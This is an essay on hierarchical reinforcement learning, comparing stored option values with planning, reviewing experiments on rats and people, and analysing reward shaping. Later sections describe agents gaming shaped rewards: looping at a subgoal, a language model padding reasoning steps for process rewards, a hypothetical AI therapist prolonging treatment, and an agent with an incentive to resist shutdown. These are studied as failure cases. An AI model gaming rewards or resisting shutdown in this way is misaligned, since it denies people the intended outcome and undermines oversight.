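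Yu and Lengyel (2026), in *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer*, tried to reduce this problem by building the predictions from whole options, because they expected an agent's route between rooms to change less than its individual steps. In their four-rooms experiment, the goal was first 10 steps from the start, then 18. All the agents had the same single actions and the same eight eigenoptions, so the repertoire could not explain differences between them. Over 20 runs, the predictions built from options changed less after the goal moved than ordinary predictions did, and agents that used them learned the second goal faster relative to the first. Both kinds of agent still had to relearn the values they computed from their predictions.

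*Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a feudal agent, in which a higher level sets subgoals for a lower one. After the task's goal moved to another room, the higher level explored while the lower level always took the action it rated best. The agent needed about 6,816 episodes to settle on a new policy, compared with about 8,620 for an agent that started from scratch. The first agent kept both its old skills for reaching subgoals and its old high-level values. The skills seem to have helped more than the values hurt, but the experiment can't measure the two effects separately.

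None of these experiments isolates the repertoire. Experiments with agents that learn skills without reward usually don't either, because researchers then give the agents a single task reward and keep it fixed. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that this leaves open how well the agents would revise what they have learned if their objectives kept changing.

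### What each change requires

An agent can therefore avoid outdated values in its chooser by keeping reward out of its predictions, provided it can find out the new reward. This settles the dispute in favour of fresh computation, but only for the chooser. The robot's route to A and its lack of a skill for C still depend on what was rewarded when it learned, and recomputing the values of its two skills changes neither.

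| Where past reward is stored | Change that makes it out of date | Sign of trouble on ordinary trips | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooser: cached values or the reward part of an option model | The pay changes at a place a skill leads to | Clear after a fall; none after a rise at a place the agent has stopped visiting | Relearn the values, with exploration; or supply new weights if the agent stores events separately |
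| Termination condition | Switching partway becomes better than continuing, or the reverse | Less reward than expected if the pay ahead has fallen | Compare current values at every step, or retrain the stopping rule |
| Intra-option policy | A reward or penalty changes along a possible route | None if a penalty disappears from a route the skill avoids | Retrain the skill cautiously, or use single actions to bypass part of it |
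| Repertoire | A place where no skill stops becomes worth reaching | None | Add a skill or restore the single actions |

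## What experiments on people and animals show

To find out whether a rat or a person stores values for skills, psychologists set up situations in which an agent that reads stored values would choose differently from one that computes them, and observe the choices. They rely on choices because they can't look in the subject's memory for a stored value, as an engineer can with the delivery robot and skill A.

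The two main hypotheses are that people choose among skills using a stored value for each skill (model-free hierarchical control) or using predictions of where each skill leads (model-based hierarchical control). Botvinick and Weinstein observed in 2014 that very little research on hierarchy in human behaviour had tried to distinguish between the two.

### Rats that keep pressing

The classic revaluation results concern a single action, pressing a lever. Dezfouli and Balleine (2012), in *Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning*, report an experiment in which 32 rats pressed a lever for sugar solution. Half earned 120 deliveries in training and half earned 360. The experimenters then let some rats fill up on sugar and others on their ordinary chow, and tested them for five minutes with a lever that no longer delivered sugar. Among the rats with less training, those full of sugar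 pressed less than those full of chow, but there was no detectable difference among the rats with more training.

Cached values could explain this if long training makes rats rely on them. But in a second test, the same rats got sugar every ten seconds without pressing, and each press delayed it by ten seconds. The rats with less training pressed less than a comparison group whose presses had no effect on the sugar, while the rats with more training again kept pressing.

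Dezfouli and Balleine argue that a cached-value account predicts the wrong result here. In the first test the rats got no feedback, so nothing would have changed their cached values. In the second, every press lost them sugar and every pause brought some, which should have lowered the value of pressing. Dezfouli and Balleine consider whether long training slows learning, but object that slow learning can't explain the first test. However, a rat with a cached value and a very low learning rate would fail both tests. They accept that some version of model-free learning might fit the results. With only eight rats in each group, the experiment could also have missed small effects.

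They propose instead that practice joins actions into sequences. Once a well-trained rat starts a sequence, the actions follow one another whatever happens along the way, and the rat no longer decides on each press. A planner chooses among the sequences and the remaining single actions, so no cached values are necessary. As support, they cite a 2010 experiment by Jin and Costa, who trained rats to press a lever a fixed number of times for food. In a part of the brain involved in habits, some neurons changed their activity at the first or last press of a sequence, and this activity did not depend on how much the action was worth.

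### The two-step task

Most of the research on people uses the two-step task, which Daw and others introduced in 2011. In *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) gave 15 people a version of it for 270 trials each. On every trial, a person first pressed one of two keys. Key 1 brought up slot machine 1 70% of the time and slot machine 2 30% of the time, and key 2 did the reverse. The person then used the same two keys to play the machine. Each choice there paid out with a probability of 0.7 or 0.2, and these probabilities changed from time to time.

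Suppose someone presses key 1, gets machine 2 even though key 2 leads there more often, and wins. A planner infers that machine 2 is good and presses key 2 next time. Someone who relies on a cached value presses key 1 again because a win followed it. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018) explain in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* that people's choices show signs of both, and that researchers have usually concluded that people mix planning with cached values.

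Dezfouli and Balleine thought action sequences could explain the same choices. If pressing key 1 and then key 2 led to a win, a person might repeat the pair as a unit. The first press would look as if it came from a cached value, even if the person had chosen the whole pair by planning.

The two explanations make different predictions about the second press. A person who is running a sequence should repeat the second press even when they face a different slot machine. The 15 people tended to do so, but only if they had won on the previous trial and had repeated their first press. They were also faster when they completed the sequence than when they broke it off, and the tendency to repeat appeared only when the second press came within 0.437 seconds. A statistical comparison gave about 99% confidence that models with sequences fitted the choices better than models with only single actions.

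This is good evidence that people run short sequences without checking their surroundings, but it doesn't show how they choose which sequence to run. Dezfouli and Balleine assumed from earlier findings in rodents that people choose by planning, but they describe their results as "silent" on whether people instead learn a cached value for each sequence. They suggest adding a third step to the task, so that an experimenter could change what the first two steps lead to and see whether people still choose the same pair of actions.

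### A task in which sequences can't imitate cached values

Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, noticed that the action-sequence explanation depends on each trial having only two possible outcomes, a win or no win. A person who performs a sequence and wins therefore needs to remember only that the sequence led to a win, not which screen she passed through.

The experimenters changed the payment to an amount between −5 and 5. A person who treated each amount as an ending would now need 11 endings and 44 probabilities. Remembering what each of the four possible final choices currently pays is much easier.

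The two explanations predict different choices after a reward reached by an unlikely route. Suppose pressing left usually leads to a green screen and pressing right to a yellow one. Someone presses left, gets yellow, presses left again and receives 5. If she plans with sequences, she learns that pressing left at the yellow screen leads to a high reward, so she will next choose a sequence that starts with right. If she has a cached value for the first press, the 5 makes her more likely to start with left.

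In two experiments, people planned which action sequences to use, as Dezfouli and Balleine had proposed, but they also repeated single actions as they would if they relied on stored values. Sequences therefore don't account for all of the behaviour that researchers had attributed to stored value.

The doctoral thesis *Habits of thought* (Morris, 2022) reports experiments in which people used only planning to choose between sequences of button presses that they had learned to treat as units. They showed no sign of cached values for these sequences. This is the closest human evidence to the view that an agent can compute a skill's value when it chooses. But a fixed sequence of button presses is a very simple skill, and unlike most options, it doesn't respond to what happens while it runs.

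### Sequences in rats

Rats might also choose sequences of actions by their outcomes. In *Evidence of Action Sequence Chunking in Goal-Directed Instrumental Conditioning*, Ostlund, Winterbauer and Balleine (2009) link the use of sequences in goal-directed behaviour to the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain. Rats with damage there could still choose between single actions according to the value of the food each one produced. The region therefore seems to be needed for choosing sequences but not for choosing single actions.

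If a rat plans which sequence to start but then runs it automatically, devaluing the food should make it start fewer sequences without changing how it runs the ones it starts. *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* reports a relevant experiment, in which rats had to poke their noses into five holes to get food. One group always used the same order, and the other had a more flexible task. When the experimenters devalued the food, the flexible group made fewer pokes at every hole. In the fixed-order group, the drop was statistically clear only at the first and third holes.

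The results for the first, second, fourth and fifth holes fit planned choice of a whole sequence, but the result for the third does not. The data were also poor, because the rats soon stopped when no food came. They completed so few sequences that the researchers had to count individual pokes instead, which makes it hard to say whether any complete sequence survived devaluation.

### Stored worth for goals

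People may rely on stored value more when they choose a goal than when they choose how to reach it. Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, propose that a person saves effort by choosing a goal out of habit and planning only how to reach it.

Suppose the woman sets out for the fishmonger, takes a wrong turning and finds a banknote in the street. She knows that the money had nothing to do with fish. If she is still more likely to set out for the fishmonger the next day, even by a different route, the reward has strengthened the goal itself, because a cached value for the first route couldn't explain the change.

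Morris found that after a reward, people kept setting the same goal, even when they knew the reward was irrelevant to their present situation. Options that had been rewarded before were also more likely to come to mind again. He suggests that such habits are useful because they narrow planning to a few promising possibilities.

An option that ends at a subgoal resembles a goal of this kind more than a string of button presses. The woman who walks to the bakery can go around a puddle or a parked van and still carry out the same option. These experiments therefore support the stored-value view, unlike the experiments on fixed sequences. The habit of bringing certain choices to mind also resembles the effect of a repertoire, since the planner doesn't evaluate choices the person never considers. However, Morris is an author of all three works on people, and other research groups would need to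 repeat the comparison between goals and sequences before anyone could rely on it.

### Where people's skills come from

Other experiments study which skills people form. In *Interplay of approximate planning strategies*, Huys, Lally and colleagues (2015) gave people a task that required planning several moves ahead. Participants used subgoals to divide up the task, which reduced the work of computing values by nearly as much as possible. They also came to favour particular sequences of moves for reaching those subgoals, and the sequences differed from person to person. Huys and colleagues describe these sequences as new complex actions, or "options".

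Daniel, Schuck and Niv (2015), in *How to divide and conquer the world one step at a time*, comment that the fragments people reused depended on their early experience with the task. Someone who works near Tottenham Court Road in London might plan a trip to the cinema around the familiar way there, while someone more often at Victoria station might take the Circle Line. Both store a path to avoid computing it again. They needn't store a value for it, so this is stored value at most in the broad sense. It may not be stored value at all if the early experience mattered because of frequency rather than reward.

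In a series of experiments by Xia and Collins, people learned multi-step strategies and reused them in new situations, in ways that models without multi-step skills couldn't explain. A large study of virtual navigation found a similar effect over a lifetime, with people better at finding their way in mazes that had the same general structure as the place where they grew up. *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* (2026) describes that study and another in which people chose between two paths of equal length and preferred the one that crossed fewer boundaries between clusters of locations.

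These findings are evidence that people have a repertoire of skills and that it affects their planning. But growing up in a town with winding streets directly affects which places a person experiences, and only indirectly which rewards they get.

Brain imaging also provides some evidence. Botvinick and Weinstein cite studies by Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues (2011) and by Diuk and colleagues that found prediction-error signals for both goals and subgoals. If the brain produces such a signal when progress towards a subgoal is better or worse than expected, it may be using something like a pseudo-reward to learn the skill. But the signal would help train an intra-option policy even if a person chose among skills entirely by planning.

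### Partly planned, partly stored

Some experiments suggest that people combine the two methods within a single choice. In *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) tested a strategy they call "plan until habit", in which a person searches a few steps ahead and then uses a stored value for the steps after that. Their task had three steps and four possible endings, only one of which held a reward at any time. The reward stayed at one ending for a while and then moved to another. One group of 15 people had 2 seconds to respond at each step, and another group of 15 had 0.7 seconds.

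People's choices fitted this mix of planning and stored values, and those with less time planned less far ahead. The same person can therefore appear to plan in one test and to rely on stored values in another, depending on the time available.

People might also store predictions separately from reward, as an agent with successor features does. If so, they should adjust better to a change in rewards than to a change in layout, such as a closed street. Momennejad and colleagues (2017) compared the two kinds of change and found that people did adjust better to new rewards. People still adjusted to the new layout to some extent, so they probably also do some planning.

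Passing a revaluation test doesn't prove that a person computes values at the moment of choice. An agent with spare time can use its model to simulate trips and update its stored values from the results, a method Sutton called Dyna in 1990. If the woman hears about the flour on Tuesday evening and lies awake imagining breakfast, her stored value for the bakery may already have fallen by Wednesday morning. She can then make the right choice at the door by reading that value.

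Kool and colleagues describe an experiment by Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014). People first learned the structure of a small two-step problem, then learned that action A was better than action B in its first state. Later, without making the first choice again, they learned something about the second step that conflicted with this preference. The experiment tested whether they would then revise the preference. Gershman and colleagues concluded that people's choices were consistent with cached values controlling behaviour while a model trains those values through simulated experience. Cells in the hippocampus of animals replay sequences of locations during rest and sleep, which could be one way a brain carries out this training.

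### Habits without values

Failing the test is just as hard to interpret. Researchers often treat habits and model-free learning as the same thing, as Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe. On that assumption, a rat that keeps pressing for food it doesn't want must be using an outdated value. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed a model, "habits without values", in which the rat may have no such value.

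In their model, each action in each situation has a habit strength, H. After every choice, the agent updates the strength of all the actions available:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ c(a) − H(s, a) ]

Here c(a) is 1 for the action the agent took and 0 for the others, and α is the step size. The formula resembles the one for learning a value but has no term for reward, so an action grows stronger each time the agent performs it, whether the result is food, an electric shock or nothing.

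Suppose the woman starts with no habits and α is 0.1. After she has walked to the bakery on 22 mornings, her habit of walking there from her front door has a strength of 1 − 0.9²², or about 0.90. Hearing about the bad flour doesn't change it. If she makes herself go to the fishmonger once, it falls to 0.81, whether the fish is good or bad.

The model also has a goal-directed system, which does take account of reward, and the two systems share control of behaviour. This explains why habits usually form around useful actions. The woman first went to the bakery because she liked the bread, and repetition then made the walk a habit. Past reward therefore shaped her habit indirectly, but she has no stored estimate of what the walk is worth.

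Such an agent fails a revaluation test just as an agent with cached values does. It can also fail Dezfouli and Balleine's second test, because each press strengthens the rat's habit even though it delays the sugar. The model also explains why people and animals tend to repeat their actions. In the 2013 experiment, people repeated their previous first press more often than not, whatever had followed it.

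A failed revaluation test therefore does not prove that the agent has stored a value. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats ignored devaluation after 31 training sessions, as other researchers had found, and responded to it after 16, but they also ignored it after only two or eight. The rats with 31 sessions reliably preferred the lever they had trained with to an unfamiliar one, while those with two or eight chose less selectively. Two sessions are unlikely to have produced a strong habit or an accurate value for one particular lever, so the early and late failures probably have different causes.

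More recent work has taken up the idea that habits don't depend on reward. Collingwood (2025), in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, points out that experimenters already define habits as links between a situation and a response that form through regular repetition, regardless of outcome. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, applied the idea to sequences. They had 60 people perform a task that built up habitual sequences and also required deliberate responses, some of which conflicted with the habit while others agreed with it. In their computational model, repetition strengthens the habit for a sequence without any contribution from reward.

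Repetition can't explain every result, however. In the two-step experiments, people were more likely to repeat their first press after a win than after a loss, although they had performed the action once in either case. Repetition also can't explain why Morris's participants kept setting the same goals after a reward. The reward may have changed a stored value, or it may have directly changed the tendency to choose that action, as in an agent trained by policy gradient. An experimenter could separate the effects of repetition and reward more cleanly by having people practise two skills equally often while rewarding one more, and then practise two equally rewarding skills unequally often.

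### What carries over to artificial agents

The same reasoning about revaluation tests applies to artificial agents. A robot that keeps going to place A after the reward there is reduced may be using an old stored value, or it may be following a trained policy that no longer contains values. An engineer can distinguish the two by deleting the stored values and repeating the test, but a psychologist can't do this with people or animals.

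The findings about how much people rely on stored value carry over less easily to machines, because people seem to rely on it partly to save effort. Kool and colleagues describe experiments in which people planned more on trials where the rewards were five times as large, but only in a version of the task where planning earned more. In that version, people who planned more received more reward, with a correlation of 0.55 among 184 people. In the original two-step task, the correlation was only 0.10 among 197 people, too small to distinguish from chance, and larger rewards had no effect on planning. Kool and colleagues conclude that the brain weighs the benefit of planning against the mental effort it takes. Planning also takes computing resources, but these demands differ from mental effort and become easier to meet as hardware improves, so a person's reliance on habitual goals is weak evidence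 that a machine would need them.

The skills in these experiments are also much simpler than those of most artificial agents. A pair of key presses takes about a second and, according to Dezfouli and Balleine, runs to its end without feedback. They point out that most work on hierarchical reinforcement learning assumes instead that each action inside a skill depends on the current state. To get closer to that work, researchers could have people practise several long skills in which each action depends on the current state, change the outcomes of those skills, and then record which skill people choose first.

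Finally, no experiment on people could establish that choosing among skills necessarily involves stored value, because people are only one kind of agent. Morris reports that people chose sequences by planning, which counts against that claim for the chooser. But those people had received rewards throughout their lives before the experiment, and nobody can remove the effects of those rewards on the rest of their skills. Park and colleagues could exclude such effects by training a robot without any reward.

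## Whether a stored skill value can become a goal in itself

In Morris's experiments, people kept setting a goal after receiving a reward that they knew was irrelevant to it. An artificial agent that stores a high value for a skill because the skill leads to reward might similarly later pursue the place where the skill ends, even when no reward follows.

Something has instrumental value if it is worth having as a means to something else, and terminal value if it is worth having for its own sake. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of a chess player who cares about protecting her queen only because it helps her win. If she began to protect the queen even in positions where giving it up would win the game, the queen would have acquired terminal value for her, a change called terminalization.

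### Three reasons to go to the bakery door

Suppose the bakery closes for good and the woman still walks to its door. At least three explanations are possible, and people often confuse them with one another.

Her estimate of return may be out of date. In that case, she goes because she expects bread, and the estimate will fall as she keeps coming home without any.

Someone who keeps walking to a bakery that has closed may be following a pseudo-reward. If she learned the walk from a bonus for reaching the door, the option's policy takes her to the door whatever is behind it. But the bonus matters only while the option runs. The higher-level policy compares options by real reward, so it stops choosing this one once it has learned that the bakery is closed.

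Or the door may have become an end. She knows there is no bread, and she would give up bread elsewhere to stand there.

| What draws her to the door | After many trips without bread | If a neighbour offers her a good loaf |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date estimate | She stops going | She takes it if she expects no better at the bakery |
| Pseudo-reward inside an option | She stops starting the walk | She takes it before she sets out, but may walk past it once the option is running |
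| An end in itself | She keeps going | She refuses it if taking it means missing the door |

The first test works only if she is still learning. If an engineer has switched off an agent's learning, the agent will keep going to the door in all three cases. A strong habit can also look like a goal in itself, but blocking her usual route with roadworks would help to tell them apart. If she wants to reach the door, she will find another street, whereas a habit of turning left at the corner gives her no reason to look for one.

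### A loop at a doorway

A stored value is a forecast of future reward, and using it only as a forecast gives an agent no incentive to stay where the value is high. That incentive arises when the agent receives the stored value itself as a reward.

Suppose an agent stands at a doorway. It can walk to a goal, which gives a reward of 10 on the third step and ends the episode, or it can walk around a loop that gives no reward and returns it to the doorway in two steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the goal is worth 0.9² × 10, or 8.1.

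A designer now adds a bonus *b* for each return to the doorway, because the doorway is on the way to the goal. The bonus arrives on the second step of every loop, so looping forever is worth

0.9b + 0.9³b + 0.9⁵b + … = 0.9b / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 4.74b

The agent still heads for the goal when the bonus is 1 and looping is worth 4.74, but it loops forever when the bonus is 2 and looping is worth 9.47. Its behavior changes at a bonus of 1.71. An agent that loops for a bonus of 2 is right about its rewards, so more learning will not stop it from looping.

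If the designer uses the doorway's stored value of 8.1 as the bonus, looping is worth 38.4. A bonus of just over a fifth of the stored value would be enough to trap the agent. Raising the goal's reward doesn't help, because it raises the doorway's value, and with it the bonus, in the same proportion. A more patient agent is easier to trap, because the share of the value needed is (1 − γ²) / γ, which is 21% when γ is 0.9 but only 2% when γ is 0.99.

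### The same value paid as a difference

There is a safe way to turn a stored value into extra reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign every state a number Φ, called its potential, and add to the reward for each step

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential, and loses when it moves back.

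If the doorway has a potential of 8.1 and every other place has a potential of 0, the first step of the loop now gives a reward of −8.1. The second gives 0.9 × 8.1, or 7.29, which discounting reduces to 6.56. Each loop therefore loses about 1.54, and looping forever has a value of −8.1. Walking to the goal also begins with a loss of 8.1, so its value is 8.1 − 8.1, or 0. Walking to the goal is still better than looping by 8.1, the same margin as without the bonus.

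This works for any potentials, including badly chosen ones. Over a whole trip, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the starting state's potential is left. All policies starting from a given state therefore lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also prove that no other kind of extra reward based on the agent's steps can guarantee this in every environment.

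*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on that paper, shows the difference with a bicycle example. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. A designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the rider gains 1 by going forward and back, and can collect more reward by repeating this indefinitely than by reaching the goal. If the designer instead uses potentials that rise by 3 with each place closer to the goal, the rider loses the 3 again on the way back. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The trained agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

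Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent that lacks those rewards but starts with stored values equal to the potentials. So if an engineer uses a doorway's value from an old task as a potential in a new one, it serves as a first guess that later rewards can correct.

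One complication for options is that an agent's stored values change as it learns. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) points out that earlier proofs assumed a state's potential stays the same. The sum still cancels if the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state equals the potential added when it arrived. If 8.1 is added when the agent arrives at the doorway, but only 5 is subtracted when it leaves because the estimate has since fallen, the agent keeps the difference.

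The other is that options end. If the sum stops after *k* steps, a term γᵏΦ(sₖ) is left over, which rewards the agent for ending in a state with a high potential. This can be useful inside an option, because a stopping bonus trains the option to reach its subgoal this way. It becomes dangerous only if the chooser also receives this reward, because the chooser can then collect it repeatedly by restarting the option.

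In *Potential Based Reward Shaping for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Gao and Toni (2015) added potential-based rewards to a MAXQ agent and proved that it converges under certain conditions. With good potentials, the agent did significantly better than ordinary MAXQ, and it could converge even when the potentials were misleading.

### How little mixing it takes

The doorway's bonus had to reach about a fifth of its value to trap the agent. In some environments a far smaller share is enough. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study reward functions that mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means. They write *r* for the true reward, V for the value of each state under the best policy, and r̂ for the reward function the agent actually receives. The two are mixed, or "conflated", to degree β if

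c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + βV

for some positive *c* and some *k*, which allow for changes of scale that don't affect which policy is best. If β is 0.1, the agent's reward is nine parts true reward and one part value.

Their example has three states. In the common state, the reward is 0 and each attempt to reach the instrumental goal succeeds with a small probability ε. At the instrumental goal, the reward is −1, and the agent can either stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state.

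Marklund and colleagues judge policies by average reward per step, without discounting. If M is 20 and ε is 1/15, the best policy averages 19/17, or about 1.12. Out of every 17 steps, it spends an average of 15 in the common state and one in each of the other two. The worst policy stays at the instrumental goal forever and averages −1.

But the instrumental goal has a high value because the terminal goal comes next. By their equations, its value is 16.8 above the common state's, close to the terminal goal's 18.9. With 10% mixing, staying at the instrumental goal therefore appears to yield 0.78 a step. Moving on appears to yield an average of 1.22, so the agent still behaves well. With 15% mixing, staying appears to yield 1.67 and moving on 1.26, so the agent stays and its true average reward is −1.

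The dividing line for these numbers is about 12.6%, based on the exact conditions that Marklund and colleagues give in the appendix to the 2025 version. If M is 1,000 and ε is 1/1,000, the line falls to about 0.2%, although the best policy earns nearly the same average as before. Their main theorem is that any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, leads to the worst outcome once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

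They identify two properties of the environment that make this possible:

- some states offer high reward, but the agent can't visit them often;
- other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

The doorway fits this description. The agent can return to it every two steps, it gives no reward of its own, and the goal gives a reward only once.

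The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise more widely, but leave a general proof to future work. They also warn that their definition is probably too strict for real cases, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

### How value gets into a reward function

Designers sometimes add rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning, but Marklund and colleagues are more concerned with reward functions that an AI system learns from people's choices. If someone picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. A common method shows people pairs of short clips of behaviour and assumes that they prefer the clip with more reward in it. But people will usually prefer a clip of a robot walking towards treasure to one of a robot walking away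 from it, even if neither robot reaches it.

Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way and choose according to value, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, given unlimited data and enough different comparisons. In the three-state example with ε = 1/15, this complete mixing traps the agent whenever M is more than about 1.08.

They think something like this happened in an experiment that Ibarz and others published in 2018. Their agent learned to play Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, from a reward function based on human feedback. To finish a level, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely instead of finishing the level, which would have ended the game.

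A hypothetical AI therapist shows what this could mean outside games. It treats compulsive hand-washing by asking patients to wait a minute before washing, then longer. A reward function learned from transcripts of good therapy would probably give credit for each short success. A cured patient stops coming, so the therapist could earn more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. Marklund and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an agent that people want to shut down. If it earns reward for steps towards being shut down, it has a reason to stay on and keep taking them.

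One remedy is to learn reward and value separately. Van Roy describes a model in which a person's choice depends on the reward within a clip plus the value of the state where the clip ends. The learner fits both functions to the choices, so a preference for walking towards treasure need not mean that the walking itself is rewarding.

### From reward functions to option values

These results concern reward functions that are wrong from the agent's point of view before it starts. An option value is something else: the agent's own estimate of how much reward will follow. To apply the results to option values, one has to add an argument such as this:

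1. The agent learns from real reward that an option ending at some subgoal is worth a lot.
2. A designer, or another part of the agent, pays some of that value as a reward for reaching the subgoal.
3. The chooser trains on this payment together with the real reward, so its reward now mixes means and ends.
4. The agent can return to the subgoal easily, but can reach the final goal only rarely or once.
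5. Training goes on long enough for the agent to discover that returning pays better.

The second and third steps carry most of the weight, and standard methods don't take them. When an agent learns from the difference between received and expected reward, it uses

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This is the real reward plus a difference of potentials, with the stored value as the potential. The agent therefore uses its stored values throughout learning, but as differences that cancel around a loop. *Subjective functions* (2025) notes that the original theory of options requires a single reward function whichever option the agent picks, so starting an option changes what the agent does but not what counts as reward for the agent as a whole.

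Pseudo-rewards are an exception inside an option, but good designs keep them out of the values used to choose among options, as Dietterich did with MAXQ's two sets of completion values. Similarly, the Manager in a feudal network doesn't learn from the Worker's pseudo-reward. If a Worker went in circles to collect it, the Manager would receive less reward and learn to set different goals.

Some other systems do use scores as rewards. For example, some researchers train language models on mathematics with rewards from a second model that scores each step of the reasoning. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that a model can then get an excessively high return by repeating unnecessary steps. In *ScalePRM* (2025), two ways of adding step scores to the reward for the final answer led models to write more and more steps as training went on, and their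 training reward rose too.

The repairs resemble potentials. The 2024 paper uses the difference between the scores of adjacent steps as the reward. If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, simply adding the scores gives a total reward of 2.4, and a fourth step increases it. With differences, the total is the first step's 0.9 however many steps follow, because the later scores cancel. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) likewise argues for rewarding the advantage of each step, meaning how much it improves the prospects of a correct answer, instead of the value of the point reached.

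Such repairs depend on how accurately the agent can compute the advantage. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and others, who note that using the exact advantage under the best policy as the reward leaves the best policies unchanged. With a learned approximation, their agents did poorly in a set of test environments, probably because small errors in the approximation need not cancel when the agent goes around a loop.

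### Whether learning corrects the value

The case against terminalization through options is that an option's value can't stay high without reward. Suppose the two-step loop once led to something good, and the agent still stores a value of 10 for it. The value for walking to the goal is correctly 8.1. The agent takes the loop, receives no reward and returns to the doorway, where the best stored value is 10. Its new estimate for the loop is therefore 0.9² × 10, or 8.1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the stored value falls to 9.05, then to 8.19 after the second loop and 7.41 after the third. That is below 8.1, so the agent now walks to the goal.

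Each time the agent acts on a stored value that no reward supports, discounting reduces that value, so nobody had to tell the agent that the loop was pointless. A goal in itself differs because it doesn't become less attractive when it leads to nothing else.

The correction requires discounting or a cost for each step. With γ at 1 and no costs, the agent's new estimate after each loop would be 10 again, so it could repeat the loop forever because of an old reward. An observer would find it hard to tell that the agent had no terminal value for the doorway in any useful sense.

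The argument that a stored value can become a goal in itself starts with agents that no longer learn. If an engineer freezes the values at 10 and 8.1, the agent loops for as long as it runs. So does a trained policy that no longer contains any values. Whether to call this a goal is partly a question of definition, but the result is the same for anyone who depends on the agent. A frozen estimate still differs from a real goal in practice, because switching learning back on would correct the estimate within three loops.

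Further learning would not correct a chooser that receives subgoal bonuses. With a bonus of 2 for each return to the subgoal, the loop's stored value settles at 9.47 instead of falling below 8.1, because the bonus makes reaching the subgoal part of the reward the agent is trained to maximize. The agent has learned that reward correctly, and the fault lies with whoever turned the value estimate into a bonus.

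So option values alone give little reason to expect terminalization in an agent that keeps learning and discounts the future. The risk is much greater in a system that uses its own value estimates as rewards, or in one that people train, freeze and then use where its learned skills no longer achieve their original purpose.

### What a subgoal leaves out

While an option runs, an agent can also treat its subgoal too much like an end in itself. One argument in AI safety research is that instrumental goals come with implicit constraints that terminal goals lack. If the woman walks to the bakery to get breakfast, she needs money when she arrives and a kitchen to come back to, so she has reason not to spend her last coins on a taxi or leave the stove on. She would lack those reasons if reaching the bakery door were all she wanted.

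A simple pseudo-reward doesn't preserve these constraints. It gives the same reward for reaching the door with a full purse as with an empty one, and discounting favours the faster route, so an option trained on it would take the taxi. Her chooser may correctly learn that this option rarely ends in breakfast and avoid it, but it can't make the option keep the money.

Reward-respecting subtasks do better, because the stopping value includes the other features of the state as well as the subgoal. Suppose the discount is 0.9 per step, having money adds 0.5 to the value of a state, and the bonus weight for the bakery door is also 0.9. Walking there in five steps and keeping her money is worth 0.9⁵ × 1.4, or 0.83. Taking a taxi gets her there in one step but uses up the money, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and she walks. If the bonus weight is 2, walking is worth 1.48 and the taxi 1.80, so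 she takes the taxi. A large enough bonus therefore outweighs the value of keeping the money, even though the stopping value includes it.

Some constraints concern goals that the agent doesn't have yet. A person puts the front-door key back on its hook because somebody will want it later, for a purpose that can't be predicted. Training a value function on the current reward doesn't teach it to value returning the key. Designers could look for constraints that help with almost any later goal, such as keeping tools in order and making changes reversible, and train every option to respect them. But strict constraints of this kind may prevent the agent from doing anything, because even ordinary actions have some irreversible effects, such as the wear on shoes from walking to the shop.

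Another answer is to leave the option unchanged and have the higher level check its effects. A planner can reject the taxi option before it starts if its option model predicts that the ride will use up the agent's money. An agent that compares current values at every step can interrupt the option during the ride if the rising fare makes switching more valuable. Both methods depend on a model or value function that accounts for the agent's money.

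### Evidence from trained agents

Terminalization occurs when a chooser learns a subgoal as a means and then keeps pursuing it for its own sake, at the expense of real reward. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a demonstration of this in a trained hierarchical agent. Researchers describe related failures under several names, so a relevant result may exist under another name. The failures they report in agents with learned subgoals are often different. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), for example, poor automatic subgoals led to options that lasted for a single state.

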